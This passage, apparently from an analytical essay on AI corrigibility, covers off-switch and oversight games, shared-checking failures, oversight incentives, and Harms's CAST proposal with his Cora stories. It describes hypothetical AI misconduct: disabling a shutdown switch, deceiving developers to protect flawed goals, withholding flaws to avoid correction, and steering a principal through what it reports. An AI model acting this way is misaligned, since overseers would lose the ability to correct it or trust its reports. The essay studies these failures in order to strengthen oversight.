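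The AI could instead wait for the answer and then decide whether to check. The threshold rises only slightly, to about 69%, because the AI now spends effort on a check only when the overseer has approved the action. Once the overseer approves, the chance that the action is bad falls from 10% to about 1% if the overseer catches 90% of bad actions, but only to about 9% if the overseer catches 14%.

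With these numbers, an AI that is unsure about its overseer has some reason to favour checking, because always checking loses at most 1 (when the overseer is perfect), while never checking can lose 2.

The original game leaves out this choice. In it, the human's decision is the AI's only source of information about the action, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list as an important limitation. They worried that an AI with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself. In mutual deference, the AI has another source but fails to use it.

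### Overseers who make mistakes

An AI has less reason to wait for someone who decides badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say the car should not give the toddler an off switch. In the invented example, if a toddler presses the switch at random half the time, waiting is worth only 1.5, so the AI would do better to act at once.

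An overseer who approves everything blocks neither good actions nor bad ones, so waiting is worth 3, the same as acting. The AI therefore has no reason to bypass the overseer. It passes the game's test of whether an AI would resist being switched off, even though the overseer provides no protection.

In the original model of human error, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. With one plausible setting of their formula, an overseer would block 27% of the good actions in the example but allow only about one in 400 of the bad ones. The model does not describe an overseer who clicks through prompts, rarely blocking a good action and missing most of the bad ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any pattern of human error and calls the original assumptions typically unrealistic.

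*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who orders an action at each step and a robot that decides whether to obey. The human knows what they want but sometimes orders the wrong thing, and the robot learns their preferences from the orders. The paper proves that the best possible robot never does worse on average than one that obeys every order, and does better unless the human is perfectly rational. Over time, it comes to obey only correct orders.

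That result requires the robot to have an accurate model of the human. In simulations, robots whose models left out something the human cared about disobeyed too often, and some did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors were more obedient than they needed to be but still did better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

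This advice does not transfer easily to approvals. In the simulations, the human chose each order from ten possible actions, so the choice gave the AI information about what they wanted. A "yes" to the AI's own proposal gives it very little information if the overseer approves nearly everything. The AI can therefore treat an approval as weak evidence of what the overseer wants, while still obeying a refusal immediately.

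Milli and colleagues also found that the best robot's choices depend on how reliable it thinks the human is. If it thinks the human almost never errs, the human's orders outweigh its prior beliefs. A simpler robot, which looks only for the preferences that best explain the orders, makes the same choices whatever it assumes about the human's reliability. The mathematically best method can therefore be riskier for an AI that may overrate its overseer.

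Nayebi (2025) proves in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that an AI can be corrigible, or willing to be corrected, and still do harm on average, and that it can do good on average without being corrigible. Nayebi's AI puts waiting for the human first, then keeping the off switch working, telling the truth and avoiding irreversible effects, and only then its task. To guarantee that this design benefits people, Nayebi has to assume a vigilant overseer, who switches the AI off whenever the available information implies that this would be better than letting it act.

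Even that assumption is easy for the overseer to meet. In the invented example, an overseer who has checked nothing should expect the action to be worth 3, so approving it every time counts as vigilant. Nayebi's guarantee holds, because it only rules out a negative average result, but a perfect checker would have raised the average from 3 to 9.

### Play or ask, trust or oversee

In the off-switch game, the human always considers the AI's request. In Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game, the human chooses whether to trust or oversee while the AI simultaneously chooses whether to ask or "play" (act on its own). If the AI asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the proposed action or shut the AI down. Otherwise, the action runs unexamined.

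Overman and Bayati prove two main theorems. The local alignment theorem says that if the AI gains by playing instead of asking at some point, the human does not lose by it. It has two assumptions:

- The game is a "potential game", in which a single shared quantity tracks both parties' gains. Whenever one party changes its own behaviour, its payoff changes by exactly as much as that quantity.
- Being asked is a burden. Whatever part of the human's payoff lies outside the shared quantity does not fall when the AI stops asking.

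The minimum-oversight theorem assumes that both parties receive the same reward, which is reduced by each unsafe action, request and act of oversight. It also assumes that some pair of behaviours, one for each party, prevents all unsafe actions. Among such pairs, the one that loses the least reward to oversight is stable, meaning that neither party can reduce that loss by changing only its own behaviour without allowing an unsafe action.

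If the human trusts out of habit, the local alignment theorem can still be true, but it isn't reassuring. Asking changes nothing when the human doesn't look, so the human is already unprotected, and the AI can stop asking without making them worse off. The burden assumption may also fail. A manager who wants a record of approvals to show an auditor benefits from being asked, even without reading the requests.

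The minimum-oversight theorem does not help in practice if the human never looks during risky moments. A safe pair of behaviours may exist, but it includes a human who does look, and the AI cannot make up for one who doesn't because its proposals come from a fixed policy.

The habit can also sustain itself when both parties are rational and want the same thing. One of Overman and Bayati's test tasks asks an AI to unlock a house for the guests at a party, although the instructions leave it unclear who was invited. Acting without oversight has an 80% chance of a penalty of 40, and asking and overseeing cost 3 each. Leaving aside the later steps of the task, these are the expected payoffs that both parties share:

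| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI plays | −32 | −35 |
| AI asks | −35 | −6 |

The outcome is best by far when the AI asks and the human oversees. But if the human never looks, asking only makes the outcome worse, and if the AI never asks, the human gains nothing by being ready to look. So the outcome where the AI plays without asking and the human trusts it without looking is also stable. With these numbers, the AI should ask only if it expects the human to look more than about 9% of the time.

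Overman and Bayati tested whether the two parties could learn to coordinate. They trained two versions of a language model on tasks like this one, one as the AI and the other as the human. On 30 tasks kept back for testing, the AI asked and the "human" oversaw about 99% of the time at risky moments and less than 4% of the time at safe ones.

The result is encouraging, but the experiment did not test whether the models could recover from habitual trust. Both models had instructions to ask or oversee when an action was risky, and they started out doing so about 85% of the time, far above the 9% threshold. Overseeing also led to a safe step every time, so the test did not include an overseer who looked but missed the problem.

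The guarantees weaken when the human has private costs, such as being tired. Overman and Bayati calculate how much the human could then lose when the AI gains by no longer asking. In their simulation, an AI crosses a grid with patches of lava, and the penalty for entering lava is 50. With those settings, private rewards or costs of up to 0.1 per step, the same as the cost of asking, would allow a loss of up to 40. This is a worst case, but a guarantee that loose would not reassure an organisation with tired overseers.

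### When either party could check

In the Oversight Game, examining an action takes both parties, but often either one could find the flaw alone. In the database example, either the AI or the overseer could have compared the two databases. In another invented example, each party can run a perfect check but loses 1 point by doing so, neither knows whether the other has checked, and both lose 100 points if a flawed plan runs. An AI loses nothing in the ordinary sense, but one trained with penalties for flaws and delays might behave as if it did.

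Let *p* be the share of plans that are flawed, and *q* the chance that each party skips its check. A party loses 1 point by checking. It loses 100 points by skipping if the plan is flawed and the other party has skipped too, so skipping loses it 100*pq* points on average. Each party would skip more often if skipping lost it less than checking, and less often if skipping lost it more. When the two behave alike, they therefore settle where the average losses are equal, at *q* = 1/(100*p*), which game theorists call a symmetric mixed equilibrium. A flawed plan runs only if both skip, so the share of all plans that are flawed and run is *pq*².

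| Share of plans that are flawed | Chance that each party skips | Plans that run flawed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% |
| 0.2% | 100% | 0.2% |

Over much of this range, more flawed plans run as the AI gets better. When flaws become rarer, skipping becomes less risky, so both parties skip more. The chance that both skip the same plan then grows faster than the flaw rate falls. Once flaws drop below 1%, nobody checks, and further improvement in the AI reduces the number of flawed plans that run. But the flaw rate has to fall from 5% to below 0.2% before fewer flawed plans run than at the start.

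In this game, each party knows exactly how often the other skips, and flawed plans run because each would rather leave the checking to the other. Mistaken trust makes the result much worse. At a flaw rate of 5%, if each party believes that the other skips only 10% of the time, the expected loss seems to be 0.5 from skipping, compared with 1 from checking. Both then skip every time, and 5% of plans run flawed, 25 times as many as in the equilibrium.

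Making one party responsible for checking solves the problem as long as flaws are common enough. If the overseer knows that the AI will not check, the overseer's expected loss from skipping the check is 5 at a flaw rate of 5% and 2 at a flaw rate of 2%. Checking leads to a smaller loss in both cases, so the overseer always checks, no flawed plan runs, and the AI has no reason to check as well. A reliable record of who has checked what would also help, because neither party could then rely on a check that had not happened.

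Naming a checker isn't enough below a flaw rate of 1%, because the named checker then gains more by skipping too, and someone else has to supply a reason to look. The illustration also assumes perfect checks. When each party misses some flaws, two independent checks catch more flaws than one check does, as the catch rates in the first section showed. An organisation could then name a checker for each question instead of for the whole plan. The AI might have to confirm that every table and archive has been copied, while the overseer decides whether anyone still needs the old database.

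### Paying people to watch a reliable AI

An employer can give people a reason to look by paying them to do it. According to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Wharton's summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as an AI's errors become rarer. Bastani and Cachon call this a human-AI contracting paradox because an employer may decide against human oversight even when it would give the best results.

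An example with invented figures shows one way this can happen. Suppose an employer cannot see whether an overseer checks, and learns only whether something went wrong. It cannot fine the overseer, so it pays a bonus whenever nothing goes wrong. A careful check takes effort that the overseer values at 1, and raises the chance of the bonus by *p*, the flaw rate. To make checking worthwhile, the bonus must be at least 1/*p*, which is 20 per plan at a flaw rate of 5% and 50 at a flaw rate of 2%. Most of this money rewards the overseer for good results that the AI would have produced anyway.

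Now suppose that each flawed plan costs the employer 1,000. At a flaw rate of 5%, it is worth paying 20 to avoid an average loss of 50. At 2%, the employer would have to pay 50 to avoid an average loss of 20, so it accepts the failures instead. An AI with a flaw rate of 3% would leave the employer worse off than one with a rate of 5%, because the employer's cheaper option would cost 30 instead of 20.

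According to Wharton, the employer can respond by limiting or delaying its use of advanced AI, relying on the AI alone, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes a similar effect in finance. A better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, which raises the worker's pay above what would compensate for the effort.

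The employer in the example pays so much because it learns little about the overseer's effort. Planting errors would help. If 8% of plans contained a planted flaw and another 2% a real one, an overseer who skipped the checks would be caught on about 10% of plans, and a bonus of 10 would be enough. Bastani and Cachon's research also suggests that AI should be predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. People would then know when to look, and the employer would not have to pay them to examine work that is nearly always right.

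An employer who names someone to check plans still faces this contracting problem, because being named doesn't make checking worth that person's effort.

### Recruiters given better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people make less effort when their AI is better. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each and pick the candidates whose mathematical ability was above a certain level. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so the right answers were known. One group worked alone. The others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and were told how accurate it was.

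The recruiters earned a bonus for accuracy. They got feedback on their judgments of the first 12 applications, to help them learn how far to trust the AI, but not on the other 32. The table gives statistically adjusted results for those 32, excluding 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Over 99% accurate AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
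| Followed the AI | Not applicable | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters with the weakest AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% accurate AI, but they did not open significantly more of the candidate's information.

The effect on accuracy is much less certain, since the gap between 75% and 74% could easily be due to chance. The weaker AI had a clearer advantage on a score that also included recruiters' confidence, but that difference was only borderline statistically significant. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a summary from Dell'Acqua's own institution, calls the results "clear and striking", which is too strong for the accuracy finding.

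Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy gap would appear if the experiment were repeated. The instructions also described the better AI in warmer words, which may have affected the recruiters as much as the percentages did. Collins also points out that the 85% accurate AI would have done far better alone than with a recruiter. Those recruiters rejected about 26% of its recommendations when only 15% were wrong. If they had stopped checking and accepted every recommendation, they would have scored 85% instead of 74%.

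Dell'Acqua also built a mathematical model in which a better AI leads to worse joint decisions. A person either relies on the AI's signal or works out the answer, which takes effort but always succeeds. Decisions are perfect if the AI is useless, because the person always makes the effort, and also if the AI is perfect, because its signal is always right. In between, the person sometimes accepts a wrong signal. The shared-checking game likewise assumes that anyone who checks finds the truth. But real recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time, so more effort from them probably would not improve much on an AI that was right 85% of the time. A better AI is most likely to make results worse where the people who stop checking were good at it.

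Collins concludes that people should leave simple prediction tasks like this one to the AI. That follows if every mistake counts the same, as it did in the experiment. In the off-switch example, one bad action cancels the benefit of six good ones. Suppose an overseer catches half of the bad actions but also blocks a quarter of the good ones. The share of correct decisions falls from 90% to 72.5%, but the average result improves from 3 to 3.75.

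## A proposal for AI whose only goal is to be correctable

The game models describe how an AI with a given goal should treat its overseer. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests choosing a different goal. Under his 2024 proposal, Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST), an AI would have no goal except to be corrigible. It would regard itself as a tool that probably has flaws, and would work to keep its principal able to find and fix them. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) turns the idea into a research plan for large general-purpose models.

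An AI whose only goal is to be correctable could easily fall into mutual deference, because deferring is its purpose. But it would also be unusually eager to have its mistakes found.

### Why correctability would be the only goal

Harms starts from the argument that almost any goal gives a capable AI a reason to resist change. An AI that wants to make paperclips will make fewer if someone gives it another goal, so it has a reason to prevent that. Developers will probably get an AI's goal slightly wrong at first. An AI with a slightly wrong version of human values would defend the error, whereas a nearly corrigible AI might help its developers correct it. Harms also considers corrigibility a much simpler target than human values, and therefore thinks training is more likely to come close to it.

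Adding a second goal could undermine this. If developers train an AI to be equally corrigible and ethical, it will learn only an approximation of ethics, and may deceive them to protect that approximation. Harms has a similar worry about Christiano's approach, in which the AI accepts correction because that is what people prefer. Suppose such an AI gives happiness more weight than people would. It has a reason to tell its overseers, since they would want to know. But it also has a reason to stay silent, because they would then correct it, and by its own flawed measure the correction would leave people in the future worse off.

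Harms also does not want developers to train the parts of corrigibility as separate goals. He imagines a spaceship captain who tells the ship's AI to switch off after the AI has taken apart the life-support system. An AI trained to stop instantly might switch off without warning the captain, whereas a corrigible one would mention the life support and offer to reassemble it first.

The drawback is that the AI would have no morals of its own. In one of Harms's stories, a man orders his AI to kill a burglar. The AI warns him that the killing could not be undone and suggests disabling the burglar instead, but obeys when he insists. In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms called his own plan extremely dangerous and said that slowing down AI development would be much wiser.

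### The principal has to catch the errors

An AI that leaves every judgment to its principal needs a principal who judges well. Harms accepts this and says that much of CAST's safety comes from wise oversight. But an AI known to be careful and humble is easy to trust, and if the principal relies on the AI to check a plan while the AI relies on the principal to do so, neither of them checks it.

In a forum discussion about a corrigible superintelligence, a commenter named Ryan said that people who let an AI make its own decisions depend on its competence in hard philosophical questions, such as what is worth wanting, whereas with a deferential AI they depend on the competence of whoever gives the orders. Ryan considered this a substantial improvement, especially if the AI was only slightly smarter than people and explained its plans well.

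Ryan was writing about catastrophic orders, but the same shift in reliance occurs when the problem is a missing archive. With the first section's invented numbers, if the AI checks nothing, replacing a careful overseer with a careless one raises the share of plans that go ahead flawed from 2% to 4.5%. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, another forum post, argues that people are often wrong about very important matters, so a corrigible AI would often accept "correction" from someone who is mistaken. Such a correction can ruin a good plan, a risk in addition to that of a careless overseer approving a bad one.

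Another participant in Ryan's discussion asked why people with AI assistants would be worse at such judgments than people are today. One of Harms's stories suggests an answer. A man who used to exercise and spend time outdoors leaves more and more physical work to his AI. The AI considers each task separately and does not mention the pattern until his health and happiness have suffered. A principal's skill at checking plans could decline in the same way, even if no single approval did noticeable harm.

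Harms also considers an AI that outpaces its principal. Someone trying to be corrigible to a preschooler, he says, would mostly do nothing, or spend days explaining what they could do in minutes. If the principal demands work too fast or complex to verify even with the AI's help, Harms considers the result partly the principal's fault. That may be fair, but the work still goes unchecked. He thinks there is perhaps a 25% chance that the world will need a corrigible AI to do work that a team of wise operators can't verify.

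### Cora and Prince

Harms's best reply to the reliance objection comes from his stories about Cora, a purely corrigible agent, and her principal, Prince. The stories show how Cora should behave, but Harms warns that Prince often uses her recklessly and should not be copied.

When Prince tells Cora to draw cats, she checks that this is unlikely to have nasty side effects. She then starts drawing, mentions that the drawings will use up art supplies, and asks Prince to tell her if he knows a cheaper method. After a few hours, she stops to ask whether he wanted this many.

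Prince tells her to build a computer-chip factory and suggests that she copy herself to speed up the work. She resists at first because any mistake in her thinking could spread through the copies. She agrees only after checking three times that he understands the risks, and then tests each copy.

Later, she notices that her ideas about medicine are becoming too complex for Prince to follow, and warns him that he may lose the ability to correct them. She offers to teach him some biology, write a book about her current views and forget some of her more unusual beliefs. She changes her thinking only after he agrees.

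An agent like Cora would probably have saved the invoices in the database example. Deleting the old database is irreversible, so she would look for anything the deletion might destroy before asking for approval. In the description of corrigibility that Potham and Harms would give a model during training, the agent double-checks that its action won't cause irreversible damage, and then does what it was told. It makes this check whether or not the principal will look too, so one of the loop's three conditions fails.

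Cora also treats Prince's inattention as a problem. When he tries to relax after a stressful week, she half-follows him around the house, because he can't correct her if he isn't paying attention. She leaves him in peace only after he explains that rest will help him correct her well. Harms lists this intrusiveness as a drawback, but an overseer who has approved forty plans without reading them may need some of it. If Cora noticed the pattern, she would presumably tell the overseer that they were no longer really correcting her.

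### Cora's habits with a principal who trusts her

Some of Cora's other habits work less well with a principal who trusts her. In one story, she watches a bird and considers telling Prince her thoughts about it, in case they contain a mistake. She decides that they are logical and not worth distracting him with. By this standard, she would tell him only about flaws she already suspects. If she wrote a copying list that left out the invoices, it may look complete to her, so she would have no reason to mention the omission.

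Cora writes all her thoughts in a journal that Prince can search. In another story, he finds in it a cheap treatment for stomach ulcers that she had not thought worth his attention. The journal is a safeguard only if the principal reads it, and a principal who trusts her has little reason to. *Unconditional Corrigibility Is Dangerous* argues that an AI can obey every order and still steer its principal by choosing what the principal hears. Cora isn't trying to steer Prince, but choosing what to tell him limits what he can correct, even when she only means to save him time.

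Prince eventually complains that Cora bothers him with trivial things. She worries that simply obeying would weaken his control, so she asks for a few minutes to discuss it. They decide what she should report immediately, what can wait and what belongs only in the journal, and they schedule a review. This is more careful than clicking past alerts until nobody reads them, as staff did at UCSF.

Whether it makes Prince a better check depends on how many of Cora's remaining concerns he reads. Suppose that Cora has 100 concerns a month, five of them serious. If she raises them all and Prince reads one in ten, he sees a serious one about every two months. If she raises only the ten that worry her most, four of them serious, and he reads eight in ten, he sees about three serious ones a month. But if trust has made him careless and he still reads only one in ten, he sees slightly fewer than before.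 Cora will learn from the review whether Prince still finds her annoying, but she won't learn which concerns he missed unless she also keeps track of what he read.

In another story, Prince sends Cora to buy bread, and at the shop she overhears that he is gluten-intolerant. She can't ask him, so she buys ordinary bread as instructed, since the shop accepts returns and the mistake would be easy to correct. This works if Prince checks what she brings home or she tells him what she heard, but if he trusts her, he may just eat the bread. An action is only reversible in practice if someone notices the mistake in time, so Cora should consider how likely Prince is to notice when she judges what she can safely leave to him.

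Obeying shutdown orders is the habit that causes the least trouble. Stopping usually does less damage than going ahead, so obeying a careless order to stop is seldom a disaster. When Prince orders Cora into a coma from which she may never wake, she obeys without protest and almost without thinking. She briefly considers warning him about the consequences, but feels sure he already understands them. Stopping can do harm halfway through a job, however. In a similar story, where Cora is painting Prince's car, she asks whether to put the paint away first.

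The danger is that Cora's reason for obeying could spread to other decisions. She shuts down quickly because she knows that her hesitation might come from flawed reasoning. If she thought the same way about approvals, she could dismiss her doubt about the invoices as another flaw in her reasoning and let Prince's "yes" settle the matter, which would be deference in belief. Elsewhere, she clearly defers in action. When Prince tells her to accept his friend Harry as a second principal, she says that this seems a very bad idea, makes sure Prince means it, and then obeys. A developer who trained a model on all these stories would need it to learn that an order to stop can override its doubts, but that an approval should not remove them.

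### Telling an informed yes from a reflexive one

Several of the stories depend on Cora making sure that Prince understands what he is approving, though they rarely explain how. The obvious method is to ask him, but a principal who approves plans by reflex can also confirm by reflex that he understands them. Someone used to pressing Enter at every prompt could confirm three times without reading. Even a sincere confirmation may not last. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians agreed that hidden predictions had no meaning, but apparently read meaning into them later.

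Cora could look for better evidence by noting whether Prince opened the list of files and how long he spent on it, or by asking him to say in his own words what the deletion will destroy. These checks involve judging Prince, which Cora already does throughout the stories, though it may seem wrong for an agent that exists to be judged by him. She predicts how he will react to her suggestions, and if he ordered her to sacrifice his life to save five other people, she would check that he was thinking clearly.

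She avoids managing Prince. He gets drunk on Friday nights, which makes him temporarily worse at correcting her. She considers secretly giving him a drug that would end his desire for alcohol, and expects that he would later be glad of it. She rejects this because it might transfer power from him to her, and openly suggests that he stop drinking. He refuses, as she expected, and she accepts his answer.

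By the same rule, Cora can tell Prince that he has stopped reading her plans, and offer shorter summaries or a second reviewer. If he tells her not to worry, she has to accept that too, though he may say it as unthinkingly as he approves her plans, because he trusts her and nothing has gone wrong. She can delay an irreversible step while she makes sure, but Harms expects a corrigible agent to obey after a reasonable delay. So even if she recognises many of his reflexive approvals, as she probably can, she cannot make him pay attention.

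How Cora asks Prince whether he has really thought about a plan also matters, because he may drop a good plan if she asks sharply or approve a bad one if she asks gently. A merely obedient AI would face the same problem. Harms argues that it might have several honest ways to check an order, some of which would lead its principal to withdraw the order and others to confirm it. The AI's choice between them would then decide whether the order stands.

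Prince and Cora could reduce this problem by agreeing on the procedure in advance, while Prince is paying attention. They might require him to name what will be lost before any deletion, or require a second person to examine the plan without knowing his answer. Cora would then apply his rule instead of improvising one to influence him. Potham and Harms also call for safeguards outside the relationship, such as certified principals, audits and review boards for high-stakes uses. An auditor could notice that a principal approves everything, even if neither the principal nor the AI considers it a problem.

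### Harms's later criticism

In 2025, Harms published a criticism of his own proposal, CAST. He still favoured it, but had found a disastrous error in his suggested formula for measuring how much power an AI leaves its principal.

The formula draws two sets of wishes at random, one for the principal and one to serve as a yardstick. The AI's score is the value of the outcome when the principal acts as though they had the yardstick wishes, minus the value of the outcome when they act on their own wishes. Both values are measured by the yardstick. Harms intended this score to reward an AI that does whatever the principal asks for through their actions.

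But the formula subtracts the value of the case where people act on their own wishes, which they nearly always do. An AI that knows what its principal really wants can therefore raise its score by making that case terrible. In an invented example, Prince is equally likely to want a picture of a cat or a dog. The right picture is worth 1, the wrong one 0 and a ruined world −10.

| What the AI does | Score when the two sets of wishes match | Score when they differ | Average |
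| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always draws what Prince asks for | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| Ruins the world if Prince asks for what he really wants, and otherwise obeys | −10 − (−10) = 0 | 1 − (−10) = 11 | 5.5 |

The destructive AI scores far higher, and a real Prince would ask for what he actually wants. Removing the subtracted part fixes this example, since the obedient AI then scores 1 and the destructive one −4.5. But Harms fears that when an order is ambiguous, the repaired formula would lead the AI to do what most possible principals would want, which might include gathering power. He recommends discarding the formula altogether. The error matters in practice because Potham and Harms had proposed using a formal measure of corrigibility as the reward when training models.

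How the error survived is also relevant to mutual deference. Harms had published the formula with a general warning about his mathematics. None of the researchers who read it seem to have noticed the problem, and as far as he knows, nobody else at MIRI seriously vetted it. He found it himself while working through a small example at someone's request. Anyone who took the readers' silence as evidence that the formula was sound would have wrongly assumed that they had checked it.

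Harms's other two criticisms concern the hope that a nearly corrigible AI would help people make it fully corrigible. He had compared this process to a ball rolling downhill into a basin, but now thinks the comparison makes it look too easy, because two AIs can behave almost alike and still have very different designs. Going from nearly to fully corrigible might require a new kind of AI, and a change that large could make things worse.

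He also expects developers to stop seeing problems long before they have fixed them all. An engineer who stops an engine's worrying noise may not have repaired the fault, but can find out by running the engine. Running a very powerful AI to find out could be catastrophic. Warnings like Cora's can mislead developers in the same way. If they correct a model until it always warns an inattentive principal in their tests, they may have taught it only to recognise those tests.

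Harms credits Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, with persuading him of the problem with the basin and helping persuade him of the last problem. According to *AI Corrigibility Debate*, the introduction to a recorded discussion between them, Gillen doubts that attempting CAST would make a superintelligent AI behave better on an early enough try.

### What researchers have tested

According to the notes to Wiblin's interview, essentially no empirical work on the proposal, such as benchmarks, training runs or papers testing it, had been done by October 2025. Harms invited collaborators and suggested starting with a benchmark of short scenarios like the Cora stories. No test of CAST itself seems to have appeared since, so the claim that a model could learn to behave like Cora remains a hypothesis.

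Potham and Harms propose training models with about 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters on examples of corrigible and incorrigible behaviour, many of them adapted from the Cora stories. Because models already associate the word "corrigibility" with ethics and long-term planning, the examples use an invented word, "anapartistic". The researchers would then check whether the models accept shutdown and new goals, report their uncertainty, and avoid gradually taking power from their principals.

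The closest experimental work tests a different idea. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a way to make a corrigible version of nearly any goal, so that an AI could keep a useful task as well. The AI predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could block changes to its goal at no cost. It then uses that prediction to choose an action, considering only the current step. The prediction already assumes that blocking is free, so the AI gains nothing by actually resisting a change. Hudson reports corrigible behaviour in simple grid worlds and in language models given the idea as a prompt.

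Harms would probably call such an agent only partly corrigible. In an online exchange about adding corrigibility to other goals, he argued that an AI making diamonds could have spent that time looking for its own flaws. This matters for mutual deference because an AI that accepts every correction is safe from one kind of failure, but it won't receive any corrections from a principal who isn't looking.

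Potham and Harms plan to train some models with simulated principals, which would make it easy to test for the loop. If the simulated principals always read carefully, a model could learn that approval is reliable evidence. Researchers could instead make some principals approve everything within seconds, then run the planted-flaw test suggested earlier for coding agents. They could also record whether the model tells the principal about the pattern of quick approvals, and what it does if the principal says not to worry.
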